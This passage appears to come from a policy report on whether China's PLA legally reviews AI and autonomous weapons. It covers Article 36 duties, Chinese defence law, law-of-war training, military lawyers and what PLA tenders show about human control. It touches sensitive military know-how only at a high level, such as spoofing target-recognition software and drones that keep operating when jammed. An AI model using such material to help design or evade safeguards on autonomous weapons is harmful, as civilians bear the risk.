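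A legal review can change more when it happens early. At the study stage, a lawyer who doubts that a missile can recognise an ambulance can ask for a different sensor. Once the factory has delivered 500 missiles, the lawyer can do little more than seek limits on where troops may fire them, and commanders will have strong reasons to resist.

### Why AI is hard to review

Test results for software that recognises targets are less dependable than the measured blast radius of an artillery shell, which stays the same when the shell is used in a different country. Suppose the PLA's reviewers receive the drone described earlier, which compares its camera images with stored images of air-defence vehicles, and it chose correctly in 98 of 100 trials on a desert range. The reviewers could learn little from that result about how the drone would perform in a port city in the rain, among cranes, fuel trucks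 and buses that its training images may not have included.

Buchan points out that developers often don't know why a neural network reaches its results, so a good record in tests "may be more luck than judgement". An enemy can also trick the software by altering how objects look, for instance by changing a school bus so that the drone mistakes it for a military transport. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to anticipate tricks that no one has tried yet.

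Updates create a separate difficulty because they may change a weapon within a month of its approval. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. Buchan would require a new review only for material changes. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but turning a program that defends China's networks into one that attacks the enemy's would. Australia goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

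Under Buchan's rule, adding pickup trucks to the drone's list of targets would surely be material, since civilians drive them. Retraining the same drone to see through snow is a harder case, because the target list stays the same while the error rate may rise or fall. Such changes can be urgent. If the enemy starts using inflatable decoys, for example, a unit will want new software within a day. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* reports that lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025 discussed how the need to modify autonomous weapons quickly to defeat enemy deception interacts with the duty to review the modifications.

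A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to review, because its behaviour can change without any update for a lawyer to examine. China's proposed ban would not cover such a weapon if it had a working abort button, so China's own reviewers would have to judge it.

### China's treaty duty and its defence law

China clearly has a treaty duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The official Chinese text of the protocol records that China deposited its accession on 14 September 1983 and that the treaty took effect for China on 14 March 1984. China made no reservation to Article 36. Its only reservation was to Article 88(2), which concerns cooperation on extradition.

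It is less clear how the duty enters Chinese law. In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Gerald Mako wrote that the National Defense Law incorporates China's commitments under the law of armed conflict because Article 70 affirms China's duty to observe treaties. But the article's wording is narrower. In the official English translation, reproduced in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* (2020), Article 70 opens with "In its military relations with foreign countries", and its requirement that China observe the treaties it has joined covers only those relations.

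Article 70 is in a chapter called "Foreign Military Relations", alongside articles on military exchanges, peacekeeping, naval escorts, joint exercises and arms control talks. One could argue that a war is a military relation with a foreign country, so Article 70 covers how the PLA fights. It is much harder to apply the article to weapons design, such as an engineer's choice of sensor for a missile. Mako is right that the law affirms treaties in general, but Article 70 is poor evidence that Chinese law requires anyone to review weapons.

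The chapter on weapons research and procurement would be the natural place for such a requirement. It asks for equipment that is "advanced in performance, reliable in quality" and easy to operate and maintain, and it sets up a system of accountability for quality. It contains nothing about legal review. (By coincidence, the law has its own Article 36, which is about training defence scientists and raising their pay.)

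Other provisions leave room for legal reviews. Article 23 requires the armed forces to obey the constitution and other laws, and Article 15 allows the Central Military Commission to issue military regulations and decide which weapons the forces will have. The commission could therefore order legal reviews without a change to the law, or it may already have done so in a secret regulation.

Military treaties enter Chinese law by two routes, according to a Chinese press article (Zhejiang Online, 2016). Most, including the Geneva Conventions, take effect directly once the legislature approves them, which helps explain how a treaty can bind China without a visible procedure. Others receive detailed domestic rules, as when China followed the Chemical Weapons Convention with lists of controlled chemicals and export regulations. The article is not fully reliable, since it wrongly lists the ban on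 cluster munitions among the treaties China has signed. But the chemical weapons example shows that China can write and publish detailed rules to carry out an arms treaty when it chooses to.

### The equipment rules

If the PLA requires legal review of new weapons, the requirement is most likely in the Central Military Commission's equipment regulations. Four sets took effect between January 2021 and March 2025, and Xi signed the order for each. A Xinhua report in Chongqing Daily (2021) covers the general regulations. *China introduces new military equipment procurement regulations*, by Cranny-Evans, Cociani and Dominguez, covers the purchasing rules. Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022) and *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) are the main summaries of the testing and research rules, respectively.

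| Subject of the rules | In force from | Articles | What the published outline covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment in general | 1 January 2021 | 100 | Duties of equipment departments, planning, budgets, management over the equipment's whole life |
| Procurement | 1 November 2021 | not reported | Combat capability and preparedness; almost no detail |
| Testing and assessment | 10 February 2022 | 56 | Tasks, content and management of tests |
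| Research | 1 March 2025 | 49 | Quality, cost, acceptance, support, safety, confidentiality |

None of the outlines mentions a legal review, but they are far too short for this to prove much. The 56 articles on testing could easily include a clause requiring a lawyer's opinion that a three-sentence news item left out. Cranny-Evans and colleagues noted that very few details had emerged about the procurement rules. Xinhua also writes such reports to announce what the leadership considers new and important. At most, the outlines suggest that legal review was not among the things the leadership wanted to advertise.

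According to the 2021 report, the regulations treat combat effectiveness as the "sole fundamental standard" for equipment work. Read literally, that leaves no room for a lawyer to reject an effective weapon. The phrase may well be a slogan against officials who buy equipment that looks good on paper but fails in the field, and slogans seldom decide particular cases. Still, a PLA lawyer who wanted to delay a promising weapon would have to argue against the wording of the commission's basic regulation.

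Grevatt (2022), reporting for the defence publisher Janes, described the purpose of the 2022 testing rules as improving weapons that China develops itself. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military think tank, told Chan, in *China’s military ‘gets final say on weapons’ with new combat-readiness rules*, that the main aim was to let the PLA "make the final decision", because it is the customer. Zhou added that the PLA also gained the right to take part in developing new weapons. A legal review needs such access, because a lawyer cannot judge an AI weapon without test results and someone to explain them. The rules thus removed one practical obstacle to early reviews, although the experts explained them entirely in terms of performance and readiness.

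The Chinese military standard GJB 3677B (2023) sets out how PLA representatives inspect equipment before accepting it from a factory, late in the procurement process. It cites seven other military standards and a 2022 Central Military Commission regulation on supervising contracts. These deal with quality control, inspection, statistics, terminology and contracts, and none concerns the law of armed conflict. This is firmer evidence than a press summary because the list is complete. But the representatives only check whether the delivered goods match the order, and a legal review would have to happen years earlier to be useful, so one would not expect to find one at this stage in any army.

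### What Chinese officials and lawyers have said about reviews

China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) acknowledged that national weapons reviews have "a positive role to play" but denied that they could settle the concerns about autonomous weapons. It argued that reviews vary from state to state and that their results have no binding legal force. China used this to argue for a new treaty. The paper does not claim that China carries out reviews itself, and it names no Chinese office responsible for them.

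The criticism was fair, because if each government judges its own weapons in private, two governments can reach opposite verdicts on the same drone. But China's own 2022 proposal has the same weakness, since it leaves most regulation to each country.

In 2016 China also expressed doubt that an autonomous weapon could distinguish civilians from soldiers, and it said such a weapon was "incapable of proportionate decisions". A reviewer who applied that view today could hardly approve an autonomous weapon for use near civilians unless a person weighed the expected harm. By 2022 China was describing some highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if they comply with proportionality, but it did not explain how anyone would establish that they do.

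More recent Chinese documents are vaguer. China's 2022 paper asked states to ensure that their weapons comply with the law and offered to exchange case studies on reducing risk, but it did not mention reviews. China's *Working paper* (2025) encouraged states to strengthen their "control capacities" over conventional weapons, and at the United Nations that October China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted that control to extend to "various fields and stages". Either phrase could cover legal reviews, but it could also cover physical security, such as locks on ammunition depots. The 2025 working paper also claims that China has faithfully fulfilled its obligations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the duty to review weapons comes from a different treaty.

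The Chinese legal scholars Li and Xie are more direct, accepting that Article 36 applies to AI weapons "with no exceptions". They want states to provide legal advisers to the people who design and program such weapons, and to develop national laws and procedures, "in particular transparency mechanisms". They also say that states that lead in AI should set an example. But they do not name a Chinese review body or a weapon that it has examined. If China had a working procedure, it would have been an obvious example to offer an international audience, though Li and Xie may not have known of one.

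The ICRC's guide has been available in Chinese since 2006, and military lawyers in Taiwan use the Chinese term for legal review of new weapons, *xin wuqi falü shencha*, so language is not the obstacle. In a 2022 article on reviews of autonomous weapons, Liao Kuei-ying, a military judge there, proposed learning from the American procedure. The article shows what an open discussion in Chinese can look like, but it is not evidence of what the PLA does.

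ICRC's *Experts discuss the control of arms in international and domestic law* (2017) describes a round table in Beijing where humanitarian lawyers met people from the Chinese government, arms manufacturers and research institutes. The ICRC's main stated worry there was arms transfers to other countries, and its account does not cover how Chinese manufacturers design their weapons.

### How other states compare

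Like China, most states have published nothing about how they review new weapons. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews, according to an estimate from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, cited by Buchan. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's compilation of national procedures (SIPRI, 2017) covers nine countries: the United States, Britain, New Zealand and six other European countries, including Germany and Sweden. Many of the states that have published nothing buy only a few small arms and build no missiles. China does not have that excuse, because its companies make nearly every kind of modern weapon and sell armed drones around the world.

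The United States never joined the Protocol and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), a public regulation of 15 pages, covers development and purchases, including those that the army rushes into service. China publishes no such document, although the Protocol requires it to review new weapons. The American policy is narrower than the treaty duty in one respect, since it covers weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general.

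Britain reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it, and promises to review a system again whenever its use or capability changes. In April 2024, Australia published a guide that includes model wording for approving a weapon as "generally lawful" subject to conditions.

Outsiders can learn from these documents who should review a weapon and when, but rarely what the reviewers decided. Buchan notes that this secrecy leads some people to doubt whether the reviews are rigorous or take place at all. A published procedure therefore does not prove that a lawyer has ever stopped a weapon. It does create an office that legislators, journalists and allies can question, and the state's own engineers can learn from it whose signature they need. Publishing the procedure reveals little secret information, as nine states have found, so China's silence about its procedure is somewhat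 more informative than its silence about results.

### Mako's test of compliance by design

Mako's June 2026 article is the most direct attempt to judge whether Chinese developers build the law into AI weapons. He uses "compliance by design" to mean that developers translate rules such as distinction and proportionality into technical features at the earliest stages, in a way that others can check later. For example, a targeting program might mark an object as hostile only above a certain level of confidence, and record the basis for each decision for an investigator. His benchmark is Western programmes, above all American ones, in which lawyers take part repeatedly as a weapon is developed.

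Mako applied it to armed drones for export, AI targeting systems, and newer projects such as drone swarms, and judged that Chinese programmes fall short. He attributes this mainly to the structure of the industry, in which a few giant state companies answer to party committees, civilian technology flows quickly into military use, and everyone is under pressure to field AI fast. He concedes that the same central control could, in theory, impose one legal standard on every laboratory and factory.

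The strength of the verdict depends on the kind of evidence behind each part of it.

| Mako's finding | What it rests on | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| China publishes no detailed review procedure | The public record | Strong evidence of secrecy, weak evidence that no reviews happen |
| "Little evidence" that export drones had abort functions or automated target discrimination from the start | What the public documentation leaves out | Weak, because sales material seldom covers early design |
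| "Little publicly available information" on early legal vetting of targeting systems | The same | Weak |
| Decision logs, monitors and records of independent legal review are "hard to find" | A comparison with American companies, which disclose more | Weak, for the same reason |
| Pressure for speed outweighs legal safeguards | The industry's structure and the party's priorities | Plausible, but an inference about motives |

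There is almost no evidence about whether legal review shaped the designs themselves, and that gap does not show that review was missing or overridden. Evidence for that could be a development plan that lists every required approval but no legal review, a former official's account of how the PLA approves weapons without a lawyer, or a case in which a general overruled a PLA lawyer's objection. Mako's article contains no such evidence. His conclusion that the Chinese system "often subordinates" legal considerations to military priorities is a claim about what happens inside the programmes, and it goes beyond his findings, which mostly describe what outsiders cannot see. Those findings better support his description of the process as opaque and impossible for outsiders to audit.

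The test is also harder for a secretive state to pass than for an open one, because safeguards must be verifiable to count and outsiders can verify only what a state or company discloses. If the PLA kept meticulous legal records in secret, its programmes would still fail. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the PLA lacks safeguards. Mako might reply that safeguards outsiders can't check do little for other countries' trust, or for a foreign army that buys a Chinese drone, which is a good argument for openness.

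Mako's test also differs from the legal duty. Article 36 obliges China to determine whether a weapon's use would be lawful. It does not oblige engineers to program proportionality into the weapon, and a state can meet the proportionality requirement by telling troops to keep the weapon away from towns. A Chinese programme could therefore fail Mako's test and still satisfy the treaty, if a competent lawyer examined the weapon early enough.

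Mako describes the export drones as mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. The pilot who decides whether to fire has to tell a soldier from a farmer, so the lack of software for that purpose is not a serious failing. The test matters much more for swarms and targeting systems, where software takes over some of those judgements. Mako reports that some Chinese programmes for such systems are said to keep a person in the loop for the final decision to attack, but he found little information about whether lawyers had any part in that choice.

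Mako recommends talks between Chinese and Western military lawyers about how they review weapons. According to the ICRC's commentary on Article 36, parties to the treaty can already ask to be informed about another state's internal procedures. A government could ask China which office conducts the reviews, at what stage that office first sees a new weapon, and whether it examines software updates. China could answer all three questions without disclosing anything about a particular weapon.

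## Training in the law of war, and the role of military lawyers

A weapon that passes its legal review can still kill unlawfully if the people using it don't know the rules or choose to ignore them, so states also have to train their forces. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to include the law in military instruction, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their subordinates know their obligations, as Sénéchaud explains in *ICRC's Role in LoAC Training Activities Worldwide*. Article 82 of the Protocol adds that commanders must have legal advisers available when necessary. According to an ICRC fact sheet in Chinese, the governments that negotiated the Protocol thought commanders would need this help because fighting was becoming more legally and technically complex.

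China had accepted all of these duties by 1983. In its 2022 working paper, it also called for systematic training for the people who use autonomous weapons, and in its 2025 white paper, it claims to be strengthening education in the ethics of military AI.

### What the PLA teaches

In May 2018 Major General Zhao Wenhua, vice principal of the PLA's National Defence University, told a workshop in Shanghai that the PLA had put the law of armed conflict into the curricula of its academies and universities. Zhao also said the PLA had invited the ICRC to provide training and had organised simulation exercises, which "achieved positive results". The remarks, reported in the ICRC's *Senior military officers seek greater respect for law of armed conflict at sea*, include no figures for hours or students and no description of what the exercises simulated.

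Zhao also called promoting the law "an important part of the PLA's political tasks". The PLA has taught the law on the political side of its organisation. The Xi'an Political Academy had a faculty of military law, and the ICRC lists Senior Colonel Wang Haiping as a professor there. In June 2004 the academy hosted a regional seminar that the PLA's General Political Department ran jointly with the ICRC.

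At that seminar Sénéchaud, who headed the ICRC's unit for relations with armed forces, advised armies to give the job to their operations staff. In the ICRC's experience, a separate directorate for the law becomes detached from the chain of command and slows the work. Sénéchaud wanted the tactics instructor to explain how to spare civilians while teaching attack and defence. An officer taught law and tactics by separate departments may never practise applying the law to tactics.

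The PLA's best-known rules of conduct, the Three Main Rules of Discipline and Eight Points for Attention, are older than the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The party standardised them in 1947, and they tell soldiers, among other things, to speak politely, pay for what they damage and not maltreat captives. *The Chinese humanitarian heritage* (He, 2001), written by someone who served as a PLA military lawyer, describes them as the basic code for every member of the PLA. The PLA's 2018 Discipline Regulations reproduce them, as Liang Zhuo (2020) notes in *Culture, Ideology and Politics*. China's Criminal Law also punishes soldiers who cruelly injure innocent inhabitants of a war zone or maltreat prisoners. According to Liang, these are the only two offences in Chinese law that resemble war crimes.

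Liang argues that traditional culture and party ideology have both encouraged Chinese people to see the law of armed conflict as a law about protecting victims. China has much less theory and legislation on how to conduct hostilities, including the choice of methods and weapons, and most of the hard questions about AI targeting are of this kind. For example, soldiers who memorise the Eight Points learn not to rob civilians, but not how certain a drone operator must be before firing at a vehicle. The academies may teach a good deal more than the Eight Points.

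The PLA has run courses on the rules for at least one type of weapon. *China* (2012), a report in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, reports that in November 2012 the Chinese delegation told other parties to the protocol on landmines that the PLA had held courses for experts as part of routine military training, along with workshops on carrying out the protocol. The rules on landmines are easier to teach than the law on AI weapons, because the protocol sets technical requirements that an instructor can list. No treaty does this for AI weapons, so an instructor would first have to work out what distinction and proportionality mean for a particular program.

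In February 2015, the Central Military Commission issued a decision on running the military according to law, which called for a common legal syllabus for all branches. The Commission did not publish the text, but Finder (2015), in *Ruling the PLA According to Law*, reconstructed much of it from official summaries. Finder does not break down the syllabus's contents. Most of the reform concerned corruption, the military courts and officers who abuse their authority, so the syllabus may deal mainly with China's own military regulations.

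Even a sympathetic account found weaknesses in the practical training. *The PLA and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a paper from the Stockholm research institute ISDP, describes the law as an integral part of PLA education and credits the PLA with "remarkable results", but also calls for it to write more of the law into its regulations and strengthen practical education and training. ISDP had hosted a PLA researcher, Lieutenant Colonel Wang Wenjuan, to study the same subject that spring. The paper's criticism is credible because the rest of it is so favourable.

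### Courses with the Red Cross

The ICRC has worked with the PLA since 1990. It employs former military officers to discuss with the PLA how to build the law of war into doctrine, training and operations, according to an ICRC brochure (2025). The table lists some of the larger events the PLA has co-hosted, including a 2011 conference with the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (2018).

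| Date | PLA partner | Subject | Who took part | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | General Political Department | The law today, and training in it | 34 representatives of armed forces | ICRC |
| November 2011 | Academy of Military Science | The law and peace operations | About 90 people from 23 countries | International Society for Military Law and the Law of War |
| September 2014 | PLA, in Xi'an | Rules governing military operations | Senior officers from 57 countries | ICRC |
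| May 2018 | National Defence University | The law of armed conflict at sea | Up to 35 officers from 19 countries | ICRC |
| 2024 | International College of Defence Studies | Legal advisers in operations | More than 20 people from 16 countries; 87 officers from 46 countries joined some sessions | ICRC |

Many of the people at these events were foreigners. If each of the other 18 countries at the Shanghai workshop sent at least one officer, at most 17 of the 35 participants were Chinese. At the 2024 seminar, Major General Xu Hui, the college's commandant, invited the ICRC to use the college as a platform for spreading the law to armed forces worldwide. The PLA is willing to discuss the law in front of foreign officers, including Americans, who attended in 2024. But a few dozen Chinese participants attend at a time, from a force of two million, so the events are poor evidence of what a missile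 officer in an ordinary brigade has learned. The courses could reach more officers if those participants teach at academies, but the published accounts do not show whether they do.

Wider teaching might not change what soldiers do either. Sénéchaud told the Xi'an seminar that instruction in the law had been remarkably widespread in the former Yugoslavia before the wars of the 1990s but had little effect. Soldiers break the rules for lack of political will, skill or suitable equipment at least as often as for lack of knowledge. Sénéchaud therefore recommended realistic exercises, and wanted the software that trains troops for urban combat to include civilians. The PLA researchers' 2025 model of robots clearing a building left civilians out, so an exercise built on it would give officers no practice in telling residents from defenders.

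### What PLA lawyers do

The Yearbook's 2012 report gives an unusually detailed count of the PLA's legal staff. That June, the PLA had 268 legal advice divisions in its higher headquarters and more than 1,600 legal consultation stations below them, with more than 1,400 military lawyers and more than 24,000 legal consultants. The report lists them all under "judicial administration" and does not describe their daily work. The network of consultation stations looks more like a service for the everyday legal problems of soldiers and their units than a source of advice on targeting.

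These figures are 14 years old, and the PLA has since reorganised its headquarters. The Yearbook's China reports for 2015 and 2016 have no section on training or legal advisers. This omission doesn't show that the work stopped, because the 2015 report also leaves out that year's military law reform.

The 2012 report gives two examples of legal advisers in the field. The PLA sent them to joint exercises with Russia, and it sent them with the naval fleets that protect merchant ships from pirates off Somalia. The report does not describe their duties on either assignment. An adviser at an exercise with Russia might advise on targets or on the legal status of Chinese troops on foreign soil.

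Off Somalia, the legal questions are probably about when sailors may board a suspicious boat, use force against pirates or detain them, which are more matters of law enforcement than of the law of armed conflict. The Chinese navy has continued the patrols, and its 47th task force completed the navy's 1,661st escort mission in May 2025, according to Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in May 2025* (2025). If lawyers still sail with the fleets, they have had many chances to advise commanders at sea but almost no experience there of judging whether an airstrike would kill too many civilians.

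American and Israeli military lawyers advise on air strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* describes research on their work that included interviews with more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel. By contrast, the available accounts of PLA lawyers include no case in which a lawyer approved, changed or blocked a target, either in an exercise or in an operation. The PLA knows that other armed forces use lawyers in this way, because it helped to host the 2024 seminar on that role.

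The 2015 reform gave lawyers a possible way to influence command decisions. According to Finder, the party committees that lead military units were to submit major decisions to the PLA's legislative affairs offices and consider their views. The reform also called for more of these offices, which Finder compares to the American military's legal corps. A plan for an air campaign could count as a major decision. But the committees can still reject the lawyers' views, and a review designed for committee decisions would be too slow for a target that appears on a screen for two minutes.

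A lawyer also needs some protection to object. Finder reports that military judges worked under the political departments and that a commander who disliked a verdict could have the judge demoted. Research that Finder cites found that most of these judges were political officers who had learned law on their own or in short courses. In November 2012, all the military judges of the Jinan Military Region attended a lecture on the law of armed conflict that the ICRC organised with a local university. The lecture would not have protected them from retaliation by a commander, and a staff lawyer who opposed a strike in wartime would probably have been at greater risk. The reform promised the courts more autonomy and legal personnel better treatment, but Finder wrote too early to judge the results.

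The evidence suggests that the PLA's legal service works mainly on discipline, regulations and soldiers' legal problems. It also has a diplomatic purpose, since the 2015 decision was meant to increase Chinese influence over international military rules. Some PLA lawyers may secretly advise on targets, as one would expect in any large force with long-range missiles, but there is no public example of this.

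### Training people to overrule a machine

The accounts of PLA legal training by the ICRC, the Yearbook, Liang and ISDP mention no course or manual on AI-assisted targeting, on overriding a machine or on refusing its advice. They also describe no drill in refusing a machine's advice, though one would be easy to design. For example, the software could mark a vehicle as a missile launcher with 90 per cent confidence while a second camera shows children beside it, and the instructor could grade the officer's response.

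These accounts do not rule out such training. They are few, several predate the current technology, and none was designed to look for instruction on AI. Finding out whether it exists would take a dedicated search of PLA academy syllabuses, training manuals and the Chinese-language military press.

Reports on ordinary training are only a little more informative. Exovera, an American research firm, catalogued roughly 170 articles that official Chinese military websites published about the four services in May 2025. None of its 14 key findings concerns legal instruction. One item is a 22-second video of a robot dog moving along a border fence, followed by six soldiers with rifles and another who holds the controller and is evidently steering it. The video can't show what that soldier has learned about the law. One month of articles about unit activities could also easily miss what academies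 teach in classrooms.

Morris and Gao (2025), in *PLA Watch #2*, describe demanding exercises by the PLA's missile units that February. The crews had to cope with enemy satellites, equipment failures, ruined roads, chemical attacks, lost communications and casualties. Morris and Gao mention no scenario involving civilians near a target or an order that might be illegal. But launch crews don't normally choose their own targets, so such scenarios would belong in a headquarters exercise, which reporters are less likely to see.

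One course in China covered the subject, but the PLA did not run it. In July 2024 the ICRC and Chinese partners held a five-day summer session in Yixing, Jiangsu province, whose curriculum included AI and autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Annual International Humanitarian Law Summer Session Held in Jiangsu* (2024) lists military experts among the instructors. According to the ICRC, an earlier session in the series had 40 participants, including people from the armed forces, the police and arms companies. A few Chinese officers and weapons manufacturers may therefore have heard how the law applies to autonomous weapons. But AI was one of many topics in a short course, which is far from the systematic training that China has recommended.

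The ICRC has also published a handbook in Chinese on how to build the law of war into the planning of military operations. It is meant for people who draft national doctrine and planning procedures, but there is no public sign that the PLA uses it. The white paper's claim about education in AI ethics remains unconfirmed, though the government could support it by publishing a course outline.

### Little combat to check the training against

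The surest test of legal training is how troops behave in war, and the PLA has not fought a large war since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. The examples He gives of Chinese troops obeying the law come from the Korean War and the border war with India in the 1960s. He wrote that Chinese forces gave prisoners in Korea the same living standard as their own soldiers, and sometimes a better one. This is a serving officer's praise for the PLA. Even if it is accurate, it concerns the treatment of captives, which Chinese military tradition has long emphasised, and not the selection of targets.

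Peacekeeping gives some Chinese troops experience of war zones. The Central Military Commission's 2012 regulations cover the education and training of peacekeepers, and the ICRC's envoy to China told China Daily (2026) that ICRC teams in war zones now regularly deal with Chinese peacekeepers. But the regulations assign peacekeepers mainly to tasks such as separating the warring sides, engineering, transport and medical work. Soldiers can do this work without having to decide whether to trust a computer's choice of target.

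## What the PLA asks suppliers to build: tenders, contracts and patents

An officer can overrule a machine only if its designers made that possible. The officer needs a screen that shows the proposed target, enough time to look at it, and a command that stops the attack. The PLA can ask suppliers for these in its tenders, which could turn China's promise of human control into engineering requirements.

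The PLA posts many such notices online. Researchers in the United States and reporters at Reuters have reviewed thousands of them, along with contract notices, patents and technical papers, mainly to find out which capabilities the PLA is trying to acquire. None set out to measure how often the PLA requires a person to approve an attack, so their findings are only indirect evidence about human control.

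### How the researchers chose the documents

The two largest studies come from CSET. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines AI-related tenders, or requests for proposal. The earlier *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines PLA notices announcing who won contracts. A Reuters review, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, covers tenders, patents and research papers. The same month, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a narrower study of tenders that call for AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

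| Study | Documents | How the researchers selected them | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 tenders from 2023 and 2024 | Keywords and a language model, then manual reading of a large subset | The PLA is trying out AI on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices from the same two years | Keywords and a language model | 1,560 organisations won at least one contract |
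| Reuters | Hundreds of papers, patents and tenders | Reporters' own selection | About two dozen concern drones that track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention |
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of tenders from six months of 2025 | Explicit mention of DeepSeek | Private companies won most of the contracts |

In both CSET studies, the researchers searched for keywords and used a language model to classify each document as AI-related or not. They also used a model to translate the tenders into English, and checked the passages they analysed against the Chinese. They counted as AI-related not only tenders for target-recognition software but also those for data collection, virtual reality equipment and factory robots, so not all 9,000 documents are for weapons projects.

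Probasco and colleagues also largely set aside tenders for robots and autonomous vehicles, which they planned to cover in later work. They included tenders where the machine had a specific task, such as reconnaissance or relaying communications. They would most likely have set aside a tender for an armed drone that picks its own targets. CSET's publication list, *Reports*, included no study of autonomous vehicles among its releases in the summer of 2026.

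The sums are small. The 2,090 award notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That might pay for a prototype or some servers, but not for a new missile. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA took 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

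Unlike a state factory that has built missiles for decades, a young company that sells image recognition may not know the PLA's standing rules. A PLA buyer who wanted human approval built into the company's product would therefore have to ask for it, either in the tender or in documents provided later.

The DeepSeek tenders are a tiny part of what the PLA buys. Its procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months. Cheung and Lau found dozens that named DeepSeek. Reuters received the study before publication but could not verify all the tenders it cited, according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2025).

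### Software that finds targets

American military doctrine divides an attack into six steps. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests for targeting software covered the first three, which are finding, identifying and tracking a target. The table lists some of their examples by step.

| Step | What the PLA requested |
|---|---|
| Find | Detection of camouflaged people; recognition of submarines from sonar |
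| Locate and identify | Classification of objects in satellite radar images and video |
| Track | Paths of moving targets, combined from several cameras |
| Choose a weapon and a time | No example among the targeting requests |
| Attack | Software that helps missiles pick out targets from background clutter, and torpedoes home in |
| Assess the result | Measurement of structural damage from drone images |

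A person would normally approve an attack at the fourth step, which is choosing the weapon and the time. The lack of examples there could mean that the PLA leaves this step to people. It could also mean that the PLA buys such software in secret, since software that chooses weapons would reveal more about its war plans than software that recognises ships. The public tenders don't show which explanation is right.

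The PLA does not specify who approves an attack in any of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe. This is unsurprising for most of the software, because the PLA could use an identically worded tender however it planned to use the results. For example, a program that recognises destroyers in satellite images might send its results to an analyst, who checks them and passes them to a commander, who orders a strike an hour later. It might also send them straight to a missile crew that has 30 seconds to fire.

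The missile and torpedo software operates closer to the moment of attack, after launch, when the crew may no longer be able to intervene. If a commander approves a missile launch against a frigate and a fishing boat drifts into the missile's path, the software determines which of the two the missile hits. Better software would spare the fishing boat more often and sink more frigates, so a request for it doesn't show whether the buyer wants to protect civilians or sink more warships.

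In one request, the PLA sought to improve its "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". Someone in camouflage is probably a soldier, but the law of armed conflict protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software that detects camouflaged people would detect these soldiers too, so someone would have to check whether a person is protected before opening fire. Probasco and colleagues report no requirement for such a check.

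Other requests could help spare civilians, whatever their purpose. Many sought software to establish the normal pattern of shipping from the signals that most vessels broadcast for safety. A crew that knows this pattern can more easily recognise a ferry and leave it alone. The crew can also more easily spot ships that depart from the pattern, which is why militaries usually want such software.

PLA buyers sometimes set exact limits on errors. For cameras guarding military bases, they asked for an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million and up to 97 per cent accuracy in recognising a face from the side. Probasco and colleagues quote no comparable limit for software that recognises targets, and they report no request for an estimate of civilian harm or a list of protected sites. The extracts are short, however, so the full tenders may contain any of these.

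### Controlling more than 80 aircraft at once

In one tender, the PLA asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles (about 320 kilometres) away. Probasco and colleagues group this system with others for coordinating autonomous machines, which suggests that the aircraft are drones. They do not report whether the aircraft would carry weapons.

"Control" here could mean that an operator gives each aircraft an area to search and leaves the flying to software. It could also mean that the operator must approve each attack. If ten of the 80 aircraft reported a target in the same minute, one operator would have six seconds to decide on each target, while ten operators would have a minute for each. Human control therefore depends as much on the number of operators as on the software, but a tender for software need not mention how many operators there will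 be.

Distance makes control even harder. A drone flying low 320 kilometres away is below the horizon, so its link to the operator has to pass through a relay aircraft or a satellite, and an enemy can jam either. China's 2022 paper describes an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time. A buyer who took this seriously would specify what an armed aircraft does when the link fails, such as returning to base or breaking off its attack. None of the studies reports a tender with such a requirement. The clearest evidence against China's promise would have been a tender for a weapon that must keep choosing targets after losing contact, but the studies don't report one of those either.

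Cheung and Lau describe papers, some from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, that report that DeepSeek's models need less computing power. Small models can run on a drone itself and keep working when jamming cuts the connection. The drone could then use the model to fly home or continue its attack. These papers are evidence of what researchers find promising, but a PLA buyer might still refuse to allow either use.

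Another tender in CSET's collection called for a control system that supports deep reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. The translated text refers to "human or agent scheduling", so the buyers apparently expected that either a person or a program might assign the tasks. This is the closest any quoted tender for unmanned systems comes to describing who decides. But it is weak evidence that the PLA would let software assign attacks, because scheduling may only mean sending drones to different areas, and the same phrase refers to simulation models.

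More recently, the PLA has considered language models for this work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. Such a model might turn a commander's order into separate tasks for each vehicle. The commander would have approved the order, but perhaps not every task the model derived from it.

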